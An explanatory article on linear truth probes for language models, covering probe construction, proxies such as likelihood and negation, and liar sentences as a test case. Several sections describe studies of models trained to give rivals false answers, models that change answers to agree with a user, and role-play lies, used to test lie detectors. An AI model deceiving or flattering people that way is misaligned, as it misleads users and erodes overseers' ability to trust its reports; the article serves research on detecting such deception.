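# Do linear probes on language models read out truth, or what the model represents about a sentence? The liar-sentence test

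## What a truth probe is and what it might measure

A truth probe is a simple classifier that labels sentences true or false. Its only input is a list of numbers that a language model computes while processing the sentence. Researchers build such probes because a model's written answers can be wrong or conflict with information the model evidently holds, and a probe might detect this. The probes do well on simple factual sentences, but it is less clear what their scores measure. They could measure truth, the way the model represents the sentence, or some property that usually accompanies truth. Sentences such as "This sentence is false" have become a test case in this dispute.

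### From a sentence to a score

A language model first splits the sentence "The city of Paris is in France." into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Here the tokens are "The", "city", "of", "Paris", "is", "in", "France" and the full stop. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers (LLaMA 30b, a 2023 model from Meta, has 60). At each layer, it computes a new list for each token from that token's previous list and the lists of the tokens before it. It uses the last token's list at the top layer to compute a probability for every possible next token, and its basic training improves these predictions.

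The activation for one token at one layer is a vector, usually with thousands of entries. Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation over "Paris" is the same whether the sentence goes on to mention France or Poland, and it cannot encode whether the whole sentence is true. Researchers therefore read the activation near the end of the sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, whose datasets many later studies reuse, used layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B over the closing full stop. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, used the last word instead and found that the choice made little difference. Marks and Tegmark were more cautious about using the last word, because its activations sometimes clustered by the word itself, with sentences ending in "China" grouped together regardless of their truth.

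A linear probe turns the activation h into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The vector w contains one weight for each entry of h, w·h is the sum of each weight times its matching entry, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Geometrically, w defines a direction in activation space, called the truth direction, and the score depends only on how far along it the activation lies.

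Suppose activations had two entries instead of thousands. Three true training sentences land at (3, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 2), and three false ones at (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0). The true ones average (3, 2) and the false ones (1, 1). A difference-in-means probe takes the gap between the averages as its direction, so w = (2, 1). (Logistic regression, the other common method, searches for the w and b that make the training labels most probable.) To put the boundary halfway between the averages, at (2, 1.5), b has to be −5.5, since 2 × 2 + 1 × 1.5 = 5.5. Now the probe meets four held-out sentences, ones that played no part in setting w and b:

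| Held-out sentence | Label | Activation | w·h + b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripoli is in Libya. | true | (3, 2) | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Five times seven is thirty-five. | true | (1, 3) | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Madrid is in Peru. | false | (1, 0) | −3.5 | 0.03 |
| Hyenas live in fresh water. | false | (0, 3) | −2.5 | 0.08 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies three of the four sentences correctly, so its held-out accuracy is 75%. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the probability that a random true sentence scores above a random false one. Here the true sentence scores higher in all four pairings, so the AUC is 1, and the probe's one error comes from where the threshold is set. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC near 0 means the probe almost always scores false sentences above true ones.

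The difference between the two measures matters in practice. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained probes on plain sentences and applied them to sentences inside a chat format. The format shifted all the scores up or down together, which made a fixed threshold useless, but the probes still mostly ranked true sentences above false ones, with an AUC of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B. In the Llama model, the ranking held only at deeper layers; at layers 24 to 30, the probe was no better than chance.

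In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma built a small truth probe on Qwen3.5-4B, an open model of modest size. The probe combined a difference-in-means direction with logistic regression and was trained on 120 labelled sentences. On 36 held-out sentences, it reached 94% accuracy and an AUC of 0.98, and its only mistakes were on arithmetic. Jansma calls it a toy example, and with only 36 test sentences, one more mistake would lower accuracy by almost three percentage points.

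A good held-out score could reflect the power of the probe more than anything in the model. To check this, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained four kinds of probe on the result. The AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.58. With the trained weights, all four probes reached 1.0 on the same sentences, so the model acquired whatever separates true from false in them through training. The labels are therefore linearly decodable. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) treats decodability as the usual criterion for saying that a model encodes a feature, but this does not establish which feature the probe decodes.

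### Truth, representation or proxy

On the truth reading, a probe's score tracks whether the sentence is true. Jansma describes the hope of finding a direction that would let people find out whether a piece of text is true, and argues against it. On the representation reading, the score tracks whether the model represents the sentence as true, rightly or wrongly. This is closer to what most probe builders say they are after. For Bao and colleagues, an ideal probe detects whether the model believes the text, and Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) use the term "belief probes" in *Truth-value judgment in language models*.

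A probe may also have learned a proxy, a property that correlates with truth in the training data but diverges from it elsewhere. Levinstein and Herrmann list many candidates, including "true and commonly believed", "true and expressed in the style of Wikipedia", "accepted by the scientific community" and "believed by person X". They take these seriously because training rewards a probe for predicting the label, which is a person's judgment of the sentence. Labels can differ from truth even in careful datasets. One dataset they used includes the statement that humans have five senses, which is not unambiguously true. Where a label follows common opinion instead of truth, a probe that tracks common opinion scores higher than one that tracks truth. Marks and Tegmark, who checked their probes against the likelihood of the text, concede that simple uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth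 from "commonly believed". Schouten and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty for the beliefs they attribute to models.

A widespread misconception pulls the readings apart. "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" is false, and many people believe it. A single yes-or-no answer cannot come out three different ways, so the comparison needs two models, one that represents the sentence as false and one that has absorbed the mistake:

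| If the score tracks ... | Model that represents it as false | Model that represents it as true |
|---|---|---|
| truth | low | low |
| the model's representation | low | high |
| common belief (a proxy) | high | high |

The catch is that somebody has to know how each model represents the sentence without asking the probe.

Sturgeon and colleagues built a dataset on a related idea. They collected claims that a historical figure would have endorsed but that are false today, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and matched them with falsehoods on the same topics that the same figure would have rejected. Because both groups are false, a probe that tracked only truth should score them alike. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text.

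If two properties agree on every training sentence, fitting a probe on those sentences cannot separate them. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how misleading this can be, using a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit correctly to an ally and report its opposite to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the game requires are the same label, so a probe fitted on those trials is a probe for both. On rival trials, the labels are opposites, so the probe's AUC for the true bit and its AUC for the required answer must add up to 1.

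Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, on this game until it gave rivals a false answer on every evaluated trial. At the final layer, the ally-fitted probe then had an AUC for truth of 0.006, averaged over three training runs. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial recovered the true bit from the same activations with an AUC of 1.000. Jayabahu notes that these probes also had about twice as many training examples and that, since the prompt contains the bit, they may be detecting a retained copy of the input rather than a judgement. Still, the low score could be explained without assuming that the model had stopped representing the bit, though the ally trials used to fit the first probe could neither confirm nor exclude that explanation.

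### Keeping the sentence and changing the world

The simplest argument against a strict truth reading needs no experiment. The model's weights and the sentence determine the activation, which determines the score. The sentence's truth value also depends on the world, so if the model and the sentence stay the same, a change in the world can alter the truth value without altering the score.

"Rishi Sunak is the current prime minister of the United Kingdom" was true on 4 July 2024 and false on 6 July. A downloaded copy of Llama 2 did not change between those dates, so a probe on that model would give the sentence the same label on both days and be wrong on one of them.

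The same point holds without the word "current", which makes the sentence claim something different each day. The sentence "Rishi Sunak is prime minister on 6 July 2024" has a fixed truth value, but a model whose training ended in 2023 would have produced the same activation for it if the election had gone the other way.

This argument applies to any classifier that uses only the activation, whether or not it is linear. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare probing to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim. The comparison fits because a scan could at best show that the person believes the claim, since her brain would be in the same state if the facts had changed without her knowing.

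The probe is in the same position as a thermometer, whose reading depends on the height of its own column of mercury. If someone held the mercury still while the room warmed up, the reading would be wrong. Thermometers still measure temperature, because in ordinary use the mercury is free to move as heat flows in from the room, and the reading follows the temperature closely enough to be useful.

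For a probe, the chain is longer. Facts influence what people write, their writing becomes training text, training sets the weights, and the weights and the sentence produce the activation. Holding the model fixed while the world changes breaks this chain near its beginning, much as holding the mercury still would. If Paris had been in another country, the books would have been different, and so would any model trained on them. The argument is strongest where the chain never existed, as with events after the training data ends. It refutes the claim that the score must be right whatever the world is like. A weaker claim is still possible, that the score rises and falls with truth over some range of sentences. The questions are then how reliably it does so and what connects it to truth.

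Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model could track truth as a means of predicting the next token. They are answering people who doubt that models represent truth at all, since training only rewards prediction. They compare models to humans, who evolved under selection for reproductive fitness but track the truth some of the time because it helps. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) describe one way this could happen in a model in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. In their training data, statements tend to appear alongside others with the same truth value, so a model that can tell whether the text so far is true or false will predict the next statement better. A one-layer toy model trained on this data develops directions that separate true statements from false ones.

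That shows a possible mechanism in a toy model, and large models may work differently. If it is the main mechanism, it suggests that a probe would mistake some common misconceptions for truths. The model learns from which claims appear together in text, and a misconception that respectable writers repeat appears alongside many true claims.

The chain also means that the three readings can overlap. A probe could follow truth because it follows the model's representation and the representation is mostly right. A probe for textbook agreement would also follow truth wherever the textbooks are right. On ordinary facts, all of these give the same scores, and calibration does not help much to tell them apart. People can check a thermometer against temperatures they have established some other way, but they most want a probe for sentences that nobody can label.

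### Sentences about themselves

A liar sentence, such as "This sentence is false," says of itself that it is false or not true. If it is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true, so neither value is consistent. A truth-teller, such as "This sentence is true," says of itself that it is true. Both values are consistent, and nothing decides between them. *Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026) starts from this contrast between having no consistent value and having two. Self-reference alone doesn't cause these problems, since "This sentence is written in English" is about itself and plainly true.

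Liar sentences look like a test because no fact about the outside world settles whether they are true. In the prime minister example, there is such a fact and the probe misses it. The probe still returns a score for a liar sentence, as it does for any string of tokens. If the probe reads out truth, it is hard to say what that score tracks. If it reads out what the model represents, there is no such puzzle, since the model may represent the sentence as true, as false, or in some other way, regardless of what logicians conclude. If the probe tracks a proxy, the score might, for example, depend on the word "false" and stay the same when that word appears in a sentence without a paradox.

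On the truth-teller, a confident score in either direction must come from something other than the facts. The harmless sentence is the control, because a probe that fails on it may be failing because of the odd wording. Jansma's probe scored the harmless sentence correctly but gave erratic scores on diagonal sentences, each of which says that the probe scores that very sentence as false. Jansma uses diagonal sentences to argue that no probe can match truth on every sentence.

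The formula gives a score of 0.5 whenever w·h + b is zero, which can happen merely because an activation resembles nothing in the training set. A score close to 0.5 on a liar sentence therefore doesn't show that the probe identifies the sentence as neither true nor false.

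## Training a truth probe and checking it against likelihood and wording

We can't interpret a probe's score on a liar sentence very well until we know what the probe responds to in ordinary sentences. That depends on the training sentences, the layer and the method for fitting the direction. Any of these choices can make the probe respond to a proxy for truth, and researchers have found several such proxies by testing probes on sentences unlike their training sentences.

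### Choosing the sentences and the layer

Marks and Tegmark built their main training set from the template "The city of [city] is in [country]", with one true and one false sentence for each city. China has many large cities, so many of the true sentences end in "China". If the false sentences had used all countries equally often, a probe could have scored well by labeling sentences that end in "China" as true. To prevent this, Marks and Tegmark drew each wrong country with a probability equal to its share of the true sentences.

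They also balanced their compound sentences, which have the form "It is the case both that ... and that ..." and are true only if both halves are. They made each half true with probability 1/√2, about 0.71, so that roughly half of the compound sentences would be true. Their other datasets include Spanish words with English translations, comparisons between numbers, and versions of the city and translation sentences with "not" added.

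The next choice is the layer. For each layer, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, compared the distance between the average true and average false activations with the variation within each group. They used the layer where the ratio of distance to variation was highest, which was layer 12 in LLaMA3-8B. Bao and colleagues used the same ratio, but in the older Llama-2-7B they found a clear peak only for the Spanish translations. Marks and Tegmark instead chose their layer by swapping activations between prompts and observing how the model's answers changed. The ratio identifies the layer where true and false statements are easiest to separate, but the feature that separates them could still be a proxy for truth.

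After fitting a direction, researchers test it on held-out sentences from the same set, then on other topics, then on other kinds of sentence. A probe that relies on something specific to city names should fail on sentences about Spanish words. One that relies on a feature shared by all affirmative sentences (those without a negation) could pass the first two tests and fail only when "not" appears.

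### Three ways to fit the direction

Logistic regression starts from labelled sentences, with y = 1 for true and y = 0 for false. It looks for the w and b that minimise the average loss over N training sentences:

loss = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where p = σ(w·h + b)

A true sentence that gets a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one that gets 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the sum most. Logistic regression chooses w to classify well, and Marks and Tegmark point out that this can pull w away from the direction along which the model encodes truth. If the activations also vary with another feature, such as topic, whose direction is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression will tilt w to reduce the interference from that feature.

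The difference-in-means probe avoids this because its direction is w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, the average activation on true sentences minus the average on false ones. When the test sentences resemble the training sentences, Marks and Tegmark correct the direction to w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where Σ is a matrix describing how the entries of the activations vary together within each group.

In the two-entry example from the previous section, the difference in means was (2, 1), and the probe wrongly scored "Five times seven is thirty-five", with an activation of (1, 3), as false. Within both the true and the false training sentences, the second entry tended to be low when the first was high. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ corrects for this pattern and gives the direction (5, 4). With the boundary again halfway between the averages, b is −16. The arithmetic sentence now gets 5 × 1 + 4 × 3 − 16 = 1, which is a score of 0.73,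 and the other three held-out sentences stay on the correct side. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression would find this same corrected direction if it had unlimited data and the two groups had the same bell-shaped spread.

Both methods need labels, and people can label only what they can judge. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs none, called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they make one text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No". The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word, so they subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts. They then look for w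 and b that make the sum of two losses small, where p⁺ and p⁻ are the scores of the two texts:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

If the scores are 0.9 for "Yes" (p⁺) and 0.2 for "No" (p⁻), the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04. Both losses are needed because a probe could bring the consistency loss to zero by giving every text 0.5, or the confidence loss to zero by giving every text 0. The answer to the question comes from averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which here gives 0.85 in favour of "Yes".

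The CCS losses don't determine which end of the direction is the true end, because scores of 0.1 and 0.9 give the same losses as 0.9 and 0.1. Burns and colleagues reported whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, though they also describe a way to choose without labels. They note that the confidence loss amounts to the law of excluded middle, on which every statement is either true or false. That law is harmless for ordinary questions, but people dispute whether it holds for liar sentences.

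A more general weakness is that many properties besides truth belong to exactly one answer in each pair. For example, a probe that perfectly tracked which answer most people would give would have a loss of zero. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) warns that although subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge.

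### The first results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, which they turned into questions with two possible answers. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, excluding one model that had already been trained on most of the datasets. Reading the answer from the models' output probabilities averaged 67.2%, and logistic regression trained with labels averaged 83.7%. They also began each prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions, to see whether the models would imitate the errors. Most of the models were not much affected. In UnifiedQA, output accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the activations held information that the answers no longer reflected, though the evidence comes from one model.

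In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network, rather than a linear probe, on labelled statements. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Azaria and Mitchell read five layers of OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, two open models from Meta, and each time trained on five topics and tested on a sixth. The classifier reached high accuracy, but all its training statements were affirmative.

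Marks and Tegmark then showed that a linear direction could transfer between very different topics. They trained probes on number comparisons using both "larger" and "smaller", such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean in English. In the 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2, the probes were more than 95% accurate with each of the three methods. A feature specific to numbers would be unlikely to transfer this well. The transfer was weaker in smaller models, and it depended on training with both kinds of comparison.

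### Adding the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier by inserting "not" into the statements. This reverses the truth value without requiring new knowledge, since anyone who knows that Paris is in France also knows that "Paris is not in France" is false. The classifier failed on the negated statements, and they concluded that it had learned a proxy for truth. CCS probes had similar trouble, which Marks and Tegmark note was especially true in models that process text from left to right.

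A property that Marks and Tegmark call "close association" would explain the failure. For example, Paris is closely associated with France but not with Poland. In the table, truth is +1 for true and −1 for false, and polarity is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated.

| Sentence | Truth (τ) | Polarity (p) | τ × p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Poland. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
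| Paris is not in Poland. | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The last column is +1 whenever the sentence names the city with its own country. It matches truth in the first two rows, so affirmative training sentences can't separate the two properties. It is the opposite of truth in the last two rows.

Bürger and colleagues used these two columns to explain the failure geometrically. They approximate each activation as

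h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average activation for that set of sentences, t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a polarity-sensitive direction. They choose t_G and t_P to make the total squared error of the approximation as small as possible. Moving along t_G goes from false to true for both kinds of sentence. Moving along t_P goes from false to true for affirmative sentences and from true to false for negated ones.

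Now take a difference-in-means probe trained only on affirmative sentences. With p = +1, the formula gives an average gap between true and false of 2(t_G + t_P), so the probe's direction is a mixture of the two. For negated sentences, the gap is 2(t_G − t_P). Whether the probe ranks true negated sentences above false ones depends on the sign of

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe also works on negated sentences. If the two are equally long, it does no better than guessing on them, and if t_P is longer, it labels the true ones false and the false ones true.

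All three occur in a single model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative city sentences, but those from layers 4 to 10 ranked negated ones backwards, with an AUC near 0. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third. In the middle layers, t_G accounted for the larger share, and the same kind of probe classified negated sentences well. Marks and Tegmark had found a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for affirmative and negated cities were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned.

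Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12 of a closely related model. Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional picture describes an intermediate stage, before the model forms a more general representation. That limits what the picture shows about models in general, but training on both affirmative and negated sentences still works in practice. When Bürger and colleagues did this, t_G separated true from false sentences of both kinds with an AUC of 0.98. On topics left out of training, logistic regression was 94.6% accurate, difference in means 92.2% and CCS 84.8%. Their own probe, which learns t_G and a polarity direction and then runs a logistic regression on those two coordinates, reached 93.9%.

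Bao and colleagues attribute the failure to weak models rather than bad probes. They trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. However, any AUC above 0.5, meaning better than chance, counted as success. They also read only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B it was again layer 12, where t_G and t_P are about equally strong, so the formula predicts mixed results. More capable models may represent truth more consistently, or they may just be further through the same change at the layer Bao and colleagues chose. Marks and Tegmark's results give some support to the capability explanation. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false sentences separated in opposite directions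 for "larger" and "smaller", but in the 70B model they separated in the same direction.

Liar sentences usually contain "not" or "false", so a probe trained only on affirmative sentences is a poor choice for the liar test. Its score could reflect the wording of the denial.

### Likelihood

Language models are trained to predict text, so likelihood is an obvious possible proxy for truth. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between the truth of each sentence and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it. For affirmative sentences, it was 0.85 in the city set and 0.95 in the Spanish translation set. For the negated versions, it was −0.63 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the sentence false.

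Negated sentences therefore test whether a probe relies on likelihood, as well as whether it relies on association. A probe that learned from both city sentences and their negations can't have relied on likelihood alone, because likelihood would have given the wrong answer for many of the negated sentences. Adding negated city sentences to the training set also made the probes better at classifying negated Spanish translations, where likelihood is misleading too.

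Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on likelihood instead of truth. They collected 10,000 texts that made no factual claim, each ending with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, and trained probes to tell the two endings apart. They then used these probes to classify factual statements as true or false. The probes were accurate on the Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95, but did worse than chance on several sets where the two are negatively correlated.

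A probe can therefore read likelihood from the activations, but likelihood isn't enough to classify statements as true or false in general. A probe trained and tested only on affirmative sentences could still be using either likelihood or truth, because the two almost coincide on those sentences.

### Rewording the sentence

A typo makes a sentence less likely without making it less true. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, used this to ask how far the separation of true from false depends on familiar wording. They took labelled statements and added typos or stray punctuation, reversed the clause order in the manner of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar the result was by its perplexity:

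perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)]

where N is now the number of tokens in the statement. If the model gives each token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, and less expected text has a higher value. For one family of models, OLMo, the training data are public, and there Haller and colleagues confirmed that perplexity closely follows how often a statement's word sequences appear in those data.

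They fitted a new probe to each altered set instead of reusing the old one. A probe trained on clean sentences might fail on misspelt ones just because the misspellings shift the activations, and that would reveal little about the model. If a probe trained on misspelt sentences also fails, true and false sentences have become harder to separate in the activations.

On the simple statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, three methods of judging truth with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct each started with an AUC of at least 0.96. The methods were a linear probe, a non-linear probe, and asking the model whether the statement is true and using the probability of its answer. All three AUCs fell as perplexity rose, with a slope of −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the non-linear probe and −0.64 for the model's answers.

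This is a problem for the truth reading, because the misspelt sentences keep their truth values, but it is less of a problem for the representation reading. The model's own answers got worse even faster than the probes did, as we would expect if the model had lost track of what the sentences claim and the probes reflected that. The decline was also about as steep on exam questions that the model answers correctly in their original wording, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain it.

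The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The slope was usually negative across ten models and four datasets, but it was only −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B and −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model. For the non-linear probe on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, Haller and colleagues report a slope of −1.76 in one place and −0.53 in another for the same model. Some alterations may also have changed the meaning of a sentence. For example, a typo that turns "Iran" into "Iraq" can make a true sentence false while its label stays the same.

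Translation hardly raised perplexity, but it lowered the AUC more than typos did at a similar perplexity. Bürger and colleagues had found that probes trained on English were only a few percentage points less accurate on German. They used at most 50 German sentences from each set, all machine-translated and then checked by a native speaker. Haller and colleagues relied on machine translation for much larger sets, so translation errors could explain some of the difference.

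Haller and colleagues found that negation did not hurt the non-linear probe's performance when they trained it on negated sentences. The activations for those sentences therefore contained the information needed to separate true from false, and the earlier classifier failed because it had learned the wrong direction from affirmative sentences.

### One truth direction or several

If a model had a single direction for truth, a probe trained on any clear set of facts should work on all others. Bürger and colleagues found some support for this. Two directions, close to t_G and t_P, accounted for most of the differences between the average true and average false activations, and adding German sentences and sentences with "and" or "or" didn't reveal a third important one. But after they removed both directions, a new probe could still separate true from false city sentences, though it failed on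 other topics. This means the activations also contain features that correlate with truth on only one topic, besides whatever general direction there is.

Poulis and colleagues then tried statements that take more work to check. Some involve counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Others are sums with up to three operations. Probes were nearly perfect on simple facts in early to middle layers, but became accurate on the sums and on counting over five or six cities only in much later layers. Counting over two cities behaved like a simple fact, probably because the model can check each city separately without counting. Directions learned from simple facts also carried over less well as the number of steps grew.

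Asking the model to assess whether a statement is correct also changed the direction that the probe learned, and it could improve transfer between factual tasks. Poulis and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how universal truth directions are, because most of it used one layer, easy statements and no instructions. The choice of layer therefore matters for liar sentences, since a layer that suits "Paris is in France" may come too early for a sentence whose truth value takes several steps to work out.

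Bao and colleagues had more success in moving from statements to answers. They trained probes on simple facts and used them to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. Before filtering, about 55% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80% of all the answers, and 64% of those were correct. The probe therefore carried over to a new format, though it still accepted many wrong answers.

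Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that models have some truth directions shared by all types of statement, some shared by a few, and some specific to one. They collected statements of five types: true by definition, empirical, logical, ethical, and true within a fiction, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the others. This is a difficulty for the view that probes read out strict truth, because the Frodo statement is true only within the fiction.

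The probes did badly on two further datasets, with an AUC of about 0.55. In one, the model had changed its answer to a science or mathematics question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true or false statement followed. Ying and colleagues counted the true statements as lies because they went against the user's request.

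A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that a general direction exists and that training on one type of statement fails to find it. One reason to be careful about calling it a direction for truth is how they labelled the dishonest-person dataset. To match those labels, a probe has to give a true statement opposite scores when it stands alone and when it follows the prompt. The facts are the same in both cases, so the score must depend on something else, such as whether the statement fits what the context calls for.

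The second reason is geometric. Suppose factual statements separate only along one direction, d₁, and flattering answers only along another, d₂, with neither kind varying along the other's direction. A probe with w = d₁ + d₂ would then classify both correctly, although the model has no feature that they share. Ying and colleagues define truth directions by what a probe can decode, and on that definition the sum counts. A reader who wants to know whether the model uses one notion of truth needs more than this. (Their own tests of what happens when one pushes the activations along each direction favoured the specific directions over the general one.)

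They could predict almost perfectly which probes would carry over to which datasets, using a measure of similarity between two probe directions:

similarity = (w_A·Σw_B) / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)]

where Σ now describes how activations vary across the whole test set. This measure explained 98% of the differences in AUC, while the ordinary angle between the directions explained 56%. The result is less surprising once one sees that the formula is simply the correlation between the two probes' raw scores, w·h, on the test sentences. If probe B works on a dataset and probe A ranks the sentences in nearly the same way, A will work too. It does show that the angle between two truth directions is a poor guide to whether they agree in practice, because most of the 8,192 dimensions hardly vary at all.

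Further training also changes how a model's activations represent truth. Probes for factual, logical, fictional and definitional truth detected flattering answers with an AUC of 0.74 in Llama-70B before it was trained as a chat assistant, and 0.62 afterwards. For the 8B model, the AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.59.

Tests of truth probes on role-play have produced conflicting results. Bürger and colleagues took probes trained on simple facts and tested them on 104 replies from 26 role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent who hides a termite problem. Their own probe distinguished clear lies from clear truths with 93.8% accuracy, against 79% for logistic regression. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 8,916 replies from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist.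 Many of eight existing probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. Each of Bürger and colleagues' scenarios had one version with a reason to lie and one without, so a probe could have relied on the difference between the prompts. It cannot do this when the prompt stays the same. Von Klinski and colleagues call for training data in which truth is not correlated with such other properties.

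### How a truth direction could arise

Ravfogel and colleagues built a one-layer toy model that developed a truth direction from text in which true statements appear with other true statements, and false with false. A small calculation shows how much a model can gain from that pattern.

In a hypothetical set of documents, half contain two true statements about capital cities and half contain two false ones. The second statement has ten possible capitals, one right and nine wrong. The best a model can do without using the first statement is to give the right capital a probability of 0.5 and split the rest evenly among the wrong ones, about 0.056 each. Its average loss, the negative log of the probability it gave to the capital that came next, is then 1.79. A model that distinguishes true first statements from false ones can give the right capital a probability of 1 after a true statement and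 split the probability evenly among the nine wrong capitals after a false one, which lowers its average loss to 1.10.

To gain this advantage, the model must already have memorised the capital in the first statement, or it can't distinguish a true statement from a false one. This fits the order of events in the toy model, which memorised individual facts within a few training steps but took longer to learn to separate true from false along a line. Its predictions then improved further. The only information the model has to carry from the first statement to the second is which of the two kinds of document this is, and one direction in the activations can represent that. Ravfogel and colleagues report evidence of the same pattern in full-sized language models.

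If this is how truth directions form, their generality should depend on which statements appear together in the training text. Facts about cities and about Spanish words both appear in reference works, where nearly everything is true, so one signal could serve for both. Someone could test this by training the toy model on documents that always pair true geography with false arithmetic, and false geography with true arithmetic. The direction that formed would still help to predict the next statement, but a probe trained on the geography should label true arithmetic as false and false arithmetic as true.

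## Testing cases where the model's view and the facts differ

A truth probe can be almost perfect on well-known facts whether it tracks truth or what the model represents. Suppose a model represents 980 of 1,000 simple statements correctly and the other 20 incorrectly. A probe that tracked truth perfectly would get all 1,000 right, and one that tracked the model's representation perfectly would get 980 right. Real probes make mistakes and datasets contain some wrong labels, so a measured accuracy of 97% would fit either kind of probe. Only the 20 statements that the model has wrong could show which kind it is, because the two probes would give them opposite scores.

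Researchers can produce more cases like these by changing what the model reads before the statement while leaving the facts alone. They can also use claims that the model gets wrong, usually because someone trained it on falsehoods. A probe's score cannot change when the world changes but the model and the sentence stay the same. The claim that probes read out truth is therefore meant here in a weaker sense, that the score follows truth reliably over some range of sentences.

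### Putting premises before a statement

Schouten and colleagues used school science questions, such as whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. Their prompts first gave relevant premises, for example that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and called each one correct. The prompts then gave one of the two answers, and the probe scored the claim that this answer was correct. In other versions, the prompt called the premises incorrect, replaced them with unrelated ones or with random characters, or left them out. None of these changes affects which answer is true.

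When the prompt called the premises correct, a logistic regression probe on Llama-2-7B, trained on prompts that also included premises, gave right answers an average score of 0.92 and wrong answers 0.10. When the prompt called the same premises incorrect, the averages changed to 0.60 and 0.40. If the probe tracked truth, its scores should not have changed.

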